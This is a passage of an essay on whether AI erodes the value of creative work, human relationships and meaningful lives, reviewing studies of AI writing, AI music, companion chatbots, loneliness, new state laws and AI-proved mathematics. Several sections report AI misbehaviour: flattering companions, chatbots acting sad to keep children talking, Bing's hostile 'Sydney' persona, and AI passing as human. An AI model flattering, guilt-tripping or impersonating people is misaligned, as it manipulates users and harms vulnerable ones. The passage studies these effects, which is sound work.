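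In the newest of these experiments, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans one of two very short AI-written stories. People rated the stories 4.72 out of 7 on average if the label named a human author, 4.52 if it named an AI and 4.37 if there was no label. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But people thought the human author had spent about 148 minutes on the story and the AI about 6, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

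A much larger project, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, did find a penalty across 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, equivalent to a drop from 5 to about 4.7 out of 7, when readers believed that AI had written or helped to write a text, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Readers found the AI-labelled work less authentic, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty. The two results may not conflict, because Todasco and Cesare's gap between the human and AI labels is about 4%, and a study of 254 people is too small to detect an effect of that size.

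The 16 experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024, when AI writing was much newer to most people, and the penalty may have changed since. Raj also cautions in PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments did not test the quality of AI work, because everyone read the same texts.

People who rate AI writing lower won't necessarily pay less for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story by GPT-4 and told half of them that a well-regarded novelist had written it. Those who knew it was AI work rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents. Even people who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. Participants may just have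 wanted to know how the story ended, so the result might not hold for someone choosing a book in a shop.

Most readers seem to care who wrote something, but too little to support the divergence argument. If art mattered mainly because of shared experience, we would expect ratings to collapse when readers learned that the author had no experience to share. But these tests use short texts by strangers, where the maker probably matters least. Someone who has followed a songwriter through a divorce and three albums would lose much more on learning that a machine had written the songs.

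### Does AI make creative work more alike?

Art could also lose value by becoming repetitive, even if each work were good. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite several studies in which using AI reduced the variety of what a group of people produced.

The best-known study is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But these stories were about a tenth more similar to one another than those written alone. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, but readers as a group ended up with less variety.

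Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment suggests that sameness isn't inevitable, because its extra training produced a separate model for each author's style. Such training helps less with new styles, which have no collected works to learn from. If different companies' models really are converging, switching between them won't restore much variety. The evidence that makes AI look less alien also makes the worry about sameness somewhat worse.

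### More than half the uploads, hardly any of the listening

The best evidence from outside experiments comes from music. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reported for the streaming service Deezer in October that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. That is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. A year earlier, the figure was just over 50,000 a day, or about a third of the total (Deezer, 2025). Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of listening.

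Even that overstates how much people listen to them. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically played by automated accounts set up to collect royalties. If that share were the same now, genuine listening to AI music would be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

The figures are weak evidence that people want human music and will go on wanting it. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few listeners come across them. Many of the people who upload them never wanted an audience. New songs by unknown human musicians also get very few plays, so a fairer test would compare those with AI songs that had the same promotion and no label.

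Other figures suggest that many people listen to AI music without noticing. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported in November that 74% of streaming users in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. One track is a small part of a library of hundreds, but somebody probably added it because they liked it.

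In a blind test for the previous year's survey, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, one person in eight would have passed by guessing (½ × ½ × ½). A pass rate of 3% would be worse than guessing, which would mean that the songs misled people.

Abel and Johnson suggest that the market may split, as it did for furniture. Some people pay extra for a handmade table, but most buy a factory-made one. Human music could survive this way but support far fewer musicians. A music industry study that Deezer took part in estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' income could be at risk by 2028. Falling incomes would give the fifth step of the divergence argument some of the support it needs, because songs have no value to anyone if nobody can afford to write them.

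### What labels can do

In the 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. By the end of the year, Deezer plans to add a switch that removes fully AI-generated music from search results. About 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music, down from 45% the year before. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if people worry about AI music.

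Labels are most useful to people who agree with Tolstoy or Dutton. If human and machine songs sound the same, someone who wants to hear from another person needs a label to tell them apart. Labels would also stop others from taking credit for work they didn't do. People who share Bell's view can ignore the labels.

Labelling a work as AI-made may change behaviour less than surveys suggest. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of people could not correctly recall the author label they had seen just before reading the story. In Abel and Johnson's study, readers who knew that AI had written their story offered just as much for the ending as other readers did.

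Assisted work is harder to label than fully generated work. About 45% of people in the 2026 survey accepted a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% objected to the artist using it to create a whole track with little human involvement. A single "AI-assisted" label would cover both a singer who used AI to remove background noise and one who generated a whole song from a one-sentence prompt. If nearly every musician used AI for something, the label would appear on nearly every song and listeners would learn almost nothing from it.

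A more informative label would list what the person did, such as writing the words or playing the guitar. Platforms would have to take much of this on trust, since software that can recognise a machine-made recording can't identify who wrote the lyrics. Live performance avoids part of the problem, because the audience can watch someone play.

### Could culture evolve without people?

Labels are useful only if people are still the audience. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could eventually replace people as the audience for culture as well as its makers. They count beliefs, customs and values as culture, along with art.

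They treat culture as something that evolves. Songs, recipes and religions compete for people's attention, and those that people copy survive. Some spread because they are useful, while others exploit human weaknesses. But until now, all of them have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do. The Shakers, an American Christian sect with several thousand members in the nineteenth century, forbade sex and had to rely on converts and adopted children, and only a handful of members are left.

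If AI systems could create, pass on and choose between ideas by themselves, an idea could thrive without benefiting people. It might spread because it is easy for AI systems to process and repeat. The Shakers dwindled partly because they believed in celibacy, but AI systems could keep a belief like that in circulation after its human followers had died out.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations online and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text that later models learned from. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to keep such characters from emerging. That is mildly reassuring, because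 people could still get rid of a pattern they disliked.

In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but live in states that other cultures dominate. Human musicians might write partly for AI listeners, as some now write to suit recommendation algorithms. People might also get much of their company from AI, and so pick up their tastes and opinions from it.

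In the severe version, culture changes too fast for people to follow. Societies learned to recognise spam and propaganda slowly, and they may not have time to adapt if AI can test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a day and keep the most persuasive. People could end up as recruits in disputes between networks of AI systems that they barely understand.

The severe version is plausible if it means faster propaganda, which needs only people who want to persuade others. A culture that no longer depends on people at all is more speculative. Somebody has to pay for the electricity and hardware that AI systems use to exchange ideas, and today that is nearly always a person or company that wants something in return. An idea that ruined the human workers who keep the machines running would also stop its own spread, unless AI had become self-sufficient.

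Even then, a machine culture that people couldn't understand might be as harmless to them as whale song. It would become dangerous if the same AI systems also ran the farms, courts and power stations, because the values they had picked up from one another would then affect how they treated people.

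## Would emotions and relationships lose their value?

Machines could take over as companions as well as artists. The critic who split p(doom) into seven layers calls the outermost one "existential ennui", the fear that machines will satisfy every social and emotional desire better than another person can. This could happen even if the AI were kind and generous. Someone who has had a bad day could call a friend who is tired and half listening, or talk to an AI that is wise, funny and never busy. The friend has the same choice, so she has less reason to pick up the phone. Eventually, people might get such good company from AI that they no longer need each other's.

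The fear combines three claims:

- People will come to prefer machines to each other.
- People will lose the skill or patience that human relationships take.
- What people get from machines is worth less than what they get from each other.

Experiments can test the claims about preference and patience, but the claim about worth is partly philosophical, and the fear depends on it. If an AI's company were as valuable as a friend's, switching to it would be no sadder than changing to a better doctor. The divergence argument implies that an AI's company is worth less, because the AI doesn't share our feelings.

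### How many people use AI for company?

How common AI companionship is depends heavily on what counts as companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a companion app, a product that plays a friend, partner or fictional character.

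About three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, according to a survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 12% for teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support. Both figures could be right if many teenagers use companions mainly for fun.

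### Do people come to prefer machines?

Many people would already rather confide in an AI than in a stranger. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three studies with 1,951 participants. Between 63% and 76% said they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI than with a human stranger. Those who chose the AI expected it to judge them much less.

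In two of the studies, the researchers then ignored these choices and randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Most of this gap came from people warming to strangers. The share wanting an AI fell from 62% to 46% among those who talked to a stranger, while it rose from 68% to 70% among those who talked to the AI.

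*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known long trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

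Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study preferences. At the start, 82% of participants said they would choose a human to talk to about personal matters, and 25% said they would choose an AI (they could pick both). After four weeks, the figures were 77% and 32%. The share choosing a human fell by 10 percentage points among those who had discussed personal topics but hardly changed among those who had discussed impersonal ones. Participants were randomly assigned their topics, so the personal conversations probably caused most of that difference. However, the trial did not record whom participants actually turned to.

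The appeal of a friendly AI can also wear off. Kirk and colleagues had their 2,028 adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, using versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of all participants became more attached to the AI while enjoying it less, so their use may have been closer to habit than friendship.

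People seem to gradually turn to AI for personal conversations, but this evidence comes nowhere near showing existential ennui. However, the long trials used models that are well out of date, and a much more capable companion might attract people more strongly.

### Does AI company relieve loneliness?

Chatting with an AI can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after either kind of chat, did not change significantly after YouTube and rose after doing nothing. Each chat group had only about 50 people.

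In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI every day for a week and felt about 6 points less lonely after each session. But loneliness also fell over the week among people who only answered a daily survey, so it isn't clear that the relief lasted from one day to the next.

Longer trials are less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's experiment with 296 first-term students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

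*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had first met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend and introduce you to others, but this is a real advantage of people rather than a flaw in the test.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm AI did no more for people's emotional or social health than a month with a cold one. The OpenAI and MIT trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall, because every participant used it. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation, and loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

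Loneliness and the use of chatbots for company may each increase the other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Lonelier people later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased that use later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. A divorce or a move to a new city could explain part of the pattern.

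### Are people losing patience with each other?

An AI companion that always agrees with you could make real people seem like hard work. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this for three weeks with 1,364 Americans. Some used no AI, while the rest discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that flattered them, was neutral or challenged their views. People who used the flattering AI spent just as much time with others, but they rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one.

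That is a small effect, and companies could probably avoid it by making their AI less flattering. But they have a commercial reason not to, since in another experiment 55% of people who tried all three versions preferred the flattering one.

AI may also reduce human contact when people don't use it as a companion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person, and their loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the other group's. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than roughly 54% of it. Their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

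Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. The trial may understate the benefit, because it did not measure how the relatives felt about being asked. It may also overstate the benefit, because participants knew which group they were in and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%).

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among users of Character.AI, a popular companion app. They surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used companions more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT experiment, because people whose social lives were shrinking for other reasons may have turned to the app.

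People were talking to each other less long before AI chatbots became common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. Text messages are a likely cause. The same article describes an experiment in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it, so AI can also help people deal with each other.

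There is therefore some evidence of lost patience, but not much. None of these experiments tested whether people were getting worse at friendship. They also mostly studied adults, although the worry about social skills is greatest for children who are still learning how to settle an argument or comfort someone.

### What does a friendship need?

Philosophers have long thought that friendship and love require more than pleasant company. They stress mutual care, vulnerability, a shared history and a partner who can't simply be replaced.

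Aristotle held that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that both know it. He thought it absurd to wish wine well, except by hoping it keeps so that you can drink it. An AI companion can give good advice and encouragement, but nobody has shown that it wants anything for the user's sake. It is just as hard for users to wish the AI well for its own sake. They can hope its servers keep running, as they might hope the wine keeps, but it's unclear what would benefit the AI itself.

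Vulnerability matters because it is part of trust. The philosopher Annette Baier described trust as accepting that someone could harm you while not expecting them to. A friend could repeat your secrets or leave you. A companion app has little to lose and seldom refuses, which is much of its appeal to people who fear judgement, but you can also learn little from its loyalty. Users are still vulnerable to the company behind the app. When Replika removed erotic role play from its companion app in 2023, some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight.

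Aristotle also quotes a proverb that people can't know each other until they have eaten a good deal of salt together. The philosopher Niko Kolodny goes further and argues that a shared history is itself a reason for love. An AI can store every conversation and recall it better than a spouse can, but a shared history includes more than conversation. A husband who sat by his wife's hospital bed also lost sleep and put his own plans aside, which a transcript of their conversations would leave out. People can even feel that they share a history with an AI when they don't. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt that warm versions of the AI knew them better, even when it couldn't access their earlier conversations.

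Robert Nozick observed that someone in love sees their partner as irreplaceable and doesn't look to "trade up" to a person with slightly better qualities. A company could copy an AI companion along with its memories, and the copy would serve just as well. The same AI would also have been equally affectionate to anyone else who opened the account. Parents, too, might have loved whichever child they had, but once they have a particular child, no other child could replace that one.

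Today's companions therefore fall well short of friendship, but their company isn't worthless. A therapist's care goes mostly one way and costs money, and patients still benefit from it. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. But in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people gave an AI companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard. Both can be true if feeling heard takes less than feeling known, as when a caller feels heard by a helpline volunteer who will never learn their name.

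### Does it matter if the feeling is the same?

Suppose an AI could make someone feel exactly as loved as a devoted partner would. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would think it was all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to use it, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as though they have. If he was right, we want more from friends than a feeling of friendship.

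People may be reluctant partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and asked whether they would return to real life. About half chose to stay, and most did when told that their real life was in prison. People seem to value reality, but other things can matter more to them.

An AI companion is also less of an illusion than the tank, since the conversation really happens and the user normally knows they are talking to an AI. Someone who enjoys it knowing this is more like a reader moved by a novel. Nozick's example applies better to someone who believes the AI loves them. Such beliefs may become more common. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm AI made people slightly more inclined to think AI is conscious.

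De Freitas and colleagues came close to testing whether people benefit from believing a chatbot is human. They told some participants that the chatbot was a person, and 32 believed it. Their loneliness fell by 10 points, compared with 7 for people who knew they were talking to an AI. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Even if it were real, most people would be upset to learn that a friend of several years was a program, however happy the friendship had made them. Their reaction would be hard to explain if only feelings mattered.

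The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about deception on a large scale. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted penalties as severe as those for counterfeiting money. Fake banknotes make people doubt real ones, and Dennett feared that fake people would similarly destroy the trust that free societies depend on.

The critic who wrote about existential ennui suspects that this way of putting it hides a more painful fear, that machines will outcompete us rather than impersonate us. Labeling AIs would address impersonation, but it would not help someone whose wife knows she is talking to an AI and prefers it to him.

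### People with no better company

Many people who talk to an AI would otherwise have no one to talk to. A housebound widow may have nobody else at three in the morning, and telling her that human friendship is better doesn't help her find a friend. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of about 1,000 students who used the chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace meals.

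This is the strongest argument for companion apps, but lonely people may also be the most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. This finding is another correlation, and Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Families have also sued AI companies over the deaths of young users.

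The argument also assumes a fixed shortage of human company. A town could pay for visitors or a lunch club, but it may be less likely to if a cheap app seems to have solved the problem.

Another reply is that an AI might one day really care. If it had its own feelings and aims, could refuse or leave, and had shared years of someone's life, most of the objections above would no longer apply. Losing human company might still be sad, as the death of a language is, but people would not be settling for an imitation. Companies selling such an AI would face a new problem, because it might leave if it were free to, and if it had to love whoever paid, it would be closer to a servant than a friend, even if it truly cared.

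### What the law now requires

In the United States, most of the new rules come from the states. By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. They commonly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, protect minors and have a procedure for users in crisis.

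The newest laws go much further for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a New York law that will prohibit a dozen chatbot features for users under 18 from January 2027. A court could order a company that breaks the law to pay damages or shut down its chatbot. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) lists pretending to be human among the prohibited features, and *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) adds simulating emotions, flattery and using things a child has confided earlier. The bill's sponsor was concerned about chatbots that act sad when a child tries to leave.

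California passed its own law in September 2026. It requires companies either to work out each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

Telling people they are talking to an AI probably does little to prevent attachment. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew this and became attached anyway, most strongly to versions that were only moderately warm. New York's limits on simulated emotion address attachment more directly, but only for children. They will also work only if they cover general-purpose assistants, which most people who want company from AI already use. Brinsa thinks New York's definition is broad enough to include them.

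Adults will remain mostly free to choose an AI that flatters them. Banning such AIs would be hard to justify on evidence of such small effects, and it would take companionship away from people who have no other. Developers could still make their AIs less flattering by default, or have them suggest calling a friend.

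## Can life have meaning if no one needs you?

In the mildest future that people worry about, everyone is safe and well supplied, friends still have time for each other, and citizens control their governments, but machines do everything better than people. A retired engineer could keep her money and rights yet find that nobody needs her, for example when she offers to fix her neighbour's boiler and learns that a robot did it overnight.

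In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom uses "post-instrumental" to describe a condition in which human effort no longer has any practical use. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines take over paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which they also remove nearly every other reason to make an effort. Bostrom thinks people could cope with the loss of jobs if their education and culture prepared them for a life of hobbies, art, sport and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to live with, because you would have no practical reason to go running if tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, or to study French if AI could edit it into your brain.

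| Source of meaning | What machines would take away | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Being useful | Any practical need for your work | People who want help from you in particular |
| Discovery | Being the first to find something out | Understanding it for yourself |
| Achievement | Results that only people could produce | Doing something you find difficult |
| Love | Many of the chores through which people show it | Caring about particular people |
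| Play | The chance to be the best in the world | Rivals of your own standard |
| Ritual | Very little | Weddings, funerals and prayer |
| Pleasure | Nothing | All of it, and perhaps much more |

Ritual is fairly safe because its value depends on who takes part. A robot could carry a coffin but couldn't mourn in a daughter's place. Love is less secure than it looks, even if people go on preferring each other to machines. Parents show much of their love by cooking, driving and helping with homework, and would need other ways to show it if their children had better cooks, drivers and tutors.

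### What makes a life meaningful?

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that meaning comes from loving things that are worth loving and actively engaging with them. She treats meaning as separate from both happiness and morality. When she stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter, she does it out of love, even though she would be happier asleep and has no duty to do it.

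Wolf's best-known example is a version of the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with something that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make Sisyphus's life good. Wolf thinks something would still be missing, because his work achieves nothing. She is similarly doubtful about someone who lives for sudoku, or who copies out *War and Peace* by hand.

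Copying books by hand was valuable work for a medieval monk, and it became an eccentric hobby only because printing presses did it better. If AI did everything better, medicine and engineering could become hobbies too. But shops already sell better butterfly costumes than most parents can sew, and that doesn't make the night Wolf spent sewing one pointless. On her account, the activities most at risk are those we value mainly for what they produce.

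Thaddeus Metz, another philosopher of meaning, sets a stricter test. According to Hammerton, Metz's theory requires people to direct their lives towards the good in a way that produces value, which they couldn't do if their efforts made no difference. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates good things. Wolf says passive appreciation is not enough, but she counts honouring something valuable as a way of engaging with it, and people could still do that.

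Bostrom also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh them against meaning. Someone who would refuse to live in Nozick's experience machine probably wouldn't accept the trade.

### Would games be enough?

Bernard Suits thought that people with nothing left to do would play games, and that this would be the best life. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because that wouldn't be golf. A farmer who harvests with a scythe is playing a game if he owns a harvesting machine and chose the scythe for the challenge, but not if he uses it because he can't afford a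 machine.

By this definition, nearly everything people do now could become a game. In a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher calls such activities "games by default". They include building your own house, hunting for food and doing scientific research when a machine could do these things for you.

In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult. He suggests scoring an achievement by giving each goal you reach one point, plus another for every smaller goal you reached on the way to it. Seven unrelated goals score 7, but seven goals score 17 if four small ones lead in pairs to two larger ones, and those two lead to a final goal. The four small goals then score 1 each, the two larger ones 3 each and the final one 7.

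This calculation doesn't depend on whether a machine could have done the same thing faster. Climbing a mountain is still an achievement even though a helicopter can reach the top. Hurka thinks many other activities are just as valuable as games, so he doesn't accept that games are the highest good. John Tasioulas, who replies to Hurka in the same work, thinks play matters more than achievement in games. If he is right, even a very bad golfer would lose little in a world of machines.

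In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of paid work, which he thinks is bad for most people most of the time. But he warns that automation outside work could block human achievement and turn people into "moral patients", who receive benefits but don't change anything themselves. This doesn't contradict Hurka, because a student who writes her own essay still achieves as much as students ever did, though she achieves nothing if she lets AI write it. Golf has a rule against carrying the ball to the hole, but outside games, people would have to resist the easy way by themselves. Danaher prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people pursue their projects in worlds made for the purpose.

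Another objection is that games might get boring. In Danaher's reconstruction of his argument, Christopher Yorke says that utopians with endless time would tire of games of pure chance, games with a known solution and eventually even chess. That would leave only games we can't yet imagine, so we can't judge whether they would be any good. Danaher replies that people could keep inventing new games, and that a machine's solution to a game may be too complicated for people to use. Yorke's *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (2018) also suggests that new games could be rewarding because they can bring out abilities nobody knew they had, much as nobody could find out they were good at pedalling before someone invented the pedal.

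But games are a poor substitute for being useful. A surgeon is proud of an operation partly because the patient would otherwise have died, and no game can offer that kind of pride unless somebody's life really depends on it. Bostrom's "artificial purpose", in which AI sets people engaging challenges, has the same limit.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* claims that people who are comfortable but no longer control their future would be living in a cage, even if it were too big for them to see the bars, and that all of human history would have been in vain. Losing control would be a real loss, but the claim about history goes too far. Sophocles' *Antigone* has moved audiences for more than 2,400 years, and nothing that happens later can change that.

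### The unemployed, the retired and the rich

In 1930 the textile factory that supported the Austrian village of Marienthal closed for good. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village soon afterwards and found that people did less once their free time was unlimited. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. They walked down the street more slowly than the women, who still had households to run.

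This is the bleakest evidence about life without work, but the villagers were also so poor that some ate cats and dogs. The families that coped best had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the most apathetic had about 19. Poverty therefore explains some of the despair, and shame probably explains more of it, since the rest of the country still expected men to work.

Retirement helps separate the effects of shame from those of idleness. In a 2014 study of German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to look for one any more. A 2021 American study led by Ayse Yemiscigil found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose on average, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked.

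Both results are encouraging for a world where nobody is expected to work. But they are weak evidence about a 20-year-old who has never been needed and never will be, because pensioners can look back on decades of being useful, and many still look after grandchildren or run local clubs.

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But in a 2004 study by Richard Arvey and colleagues, about 85% of 117 American lottery winners went on working. Some may not have won enough to retire on, but others presumably wanted something from work besides the pay. In a fully automated world, they couldn't keep a job in which people relied on them.

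### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and free programs now beat every human player. Yet chess is more popular than ever. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and millions of people watch grandmasters play even though a program on a phone plays better.

Go players had a harder time at first. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, four games to one. Lee retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better and more original decisions once superhuman programs existed.

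These games are good evidence for Suits's view, but they are an easy case. Nobody ever needed anyone to win at chess, so machines that play better did not make players less useful. Most players had also never been the best in their town. Lee's experience may be a better guide for people whose sense of purpose depends on doing something nobody else can do.

### How mathematicians reacted in 2026

Mathematics is a closer test because mathematicians thought they were making discoveries the world would lack without them. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts being asked one November evening whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says he advised against being sure, and woke the next morning to the news that AI had proved it.

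The Riemann hypothesis implies that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected pattern. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer code and passed its checks within a day. Yates compares the news to waking up to find that a mountain you have always seen from your bedroom window has disappeared.

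According to Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* (2026), Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had caused "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Aaronson says that if he proves another theorem, he doesn't expect it to be "because I'm actually needed to prove it". The same article reports that at a Berkeley talk two days after OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, warned students that the profession they were training for might not exist. The audience responded with anger.

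On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Nicholas Williams thought it was sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton was angry. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

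Others were thrilled. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that one of the October proofs would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal", the top prize in mathematics. Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems, and concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what they do. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a mathematician describes waking up every morning excited about the future of the field. But the same post mentions a doctoral student who began to wonder what the point was after ChatGPT proved, on its first attempt, a step that had held up their research.

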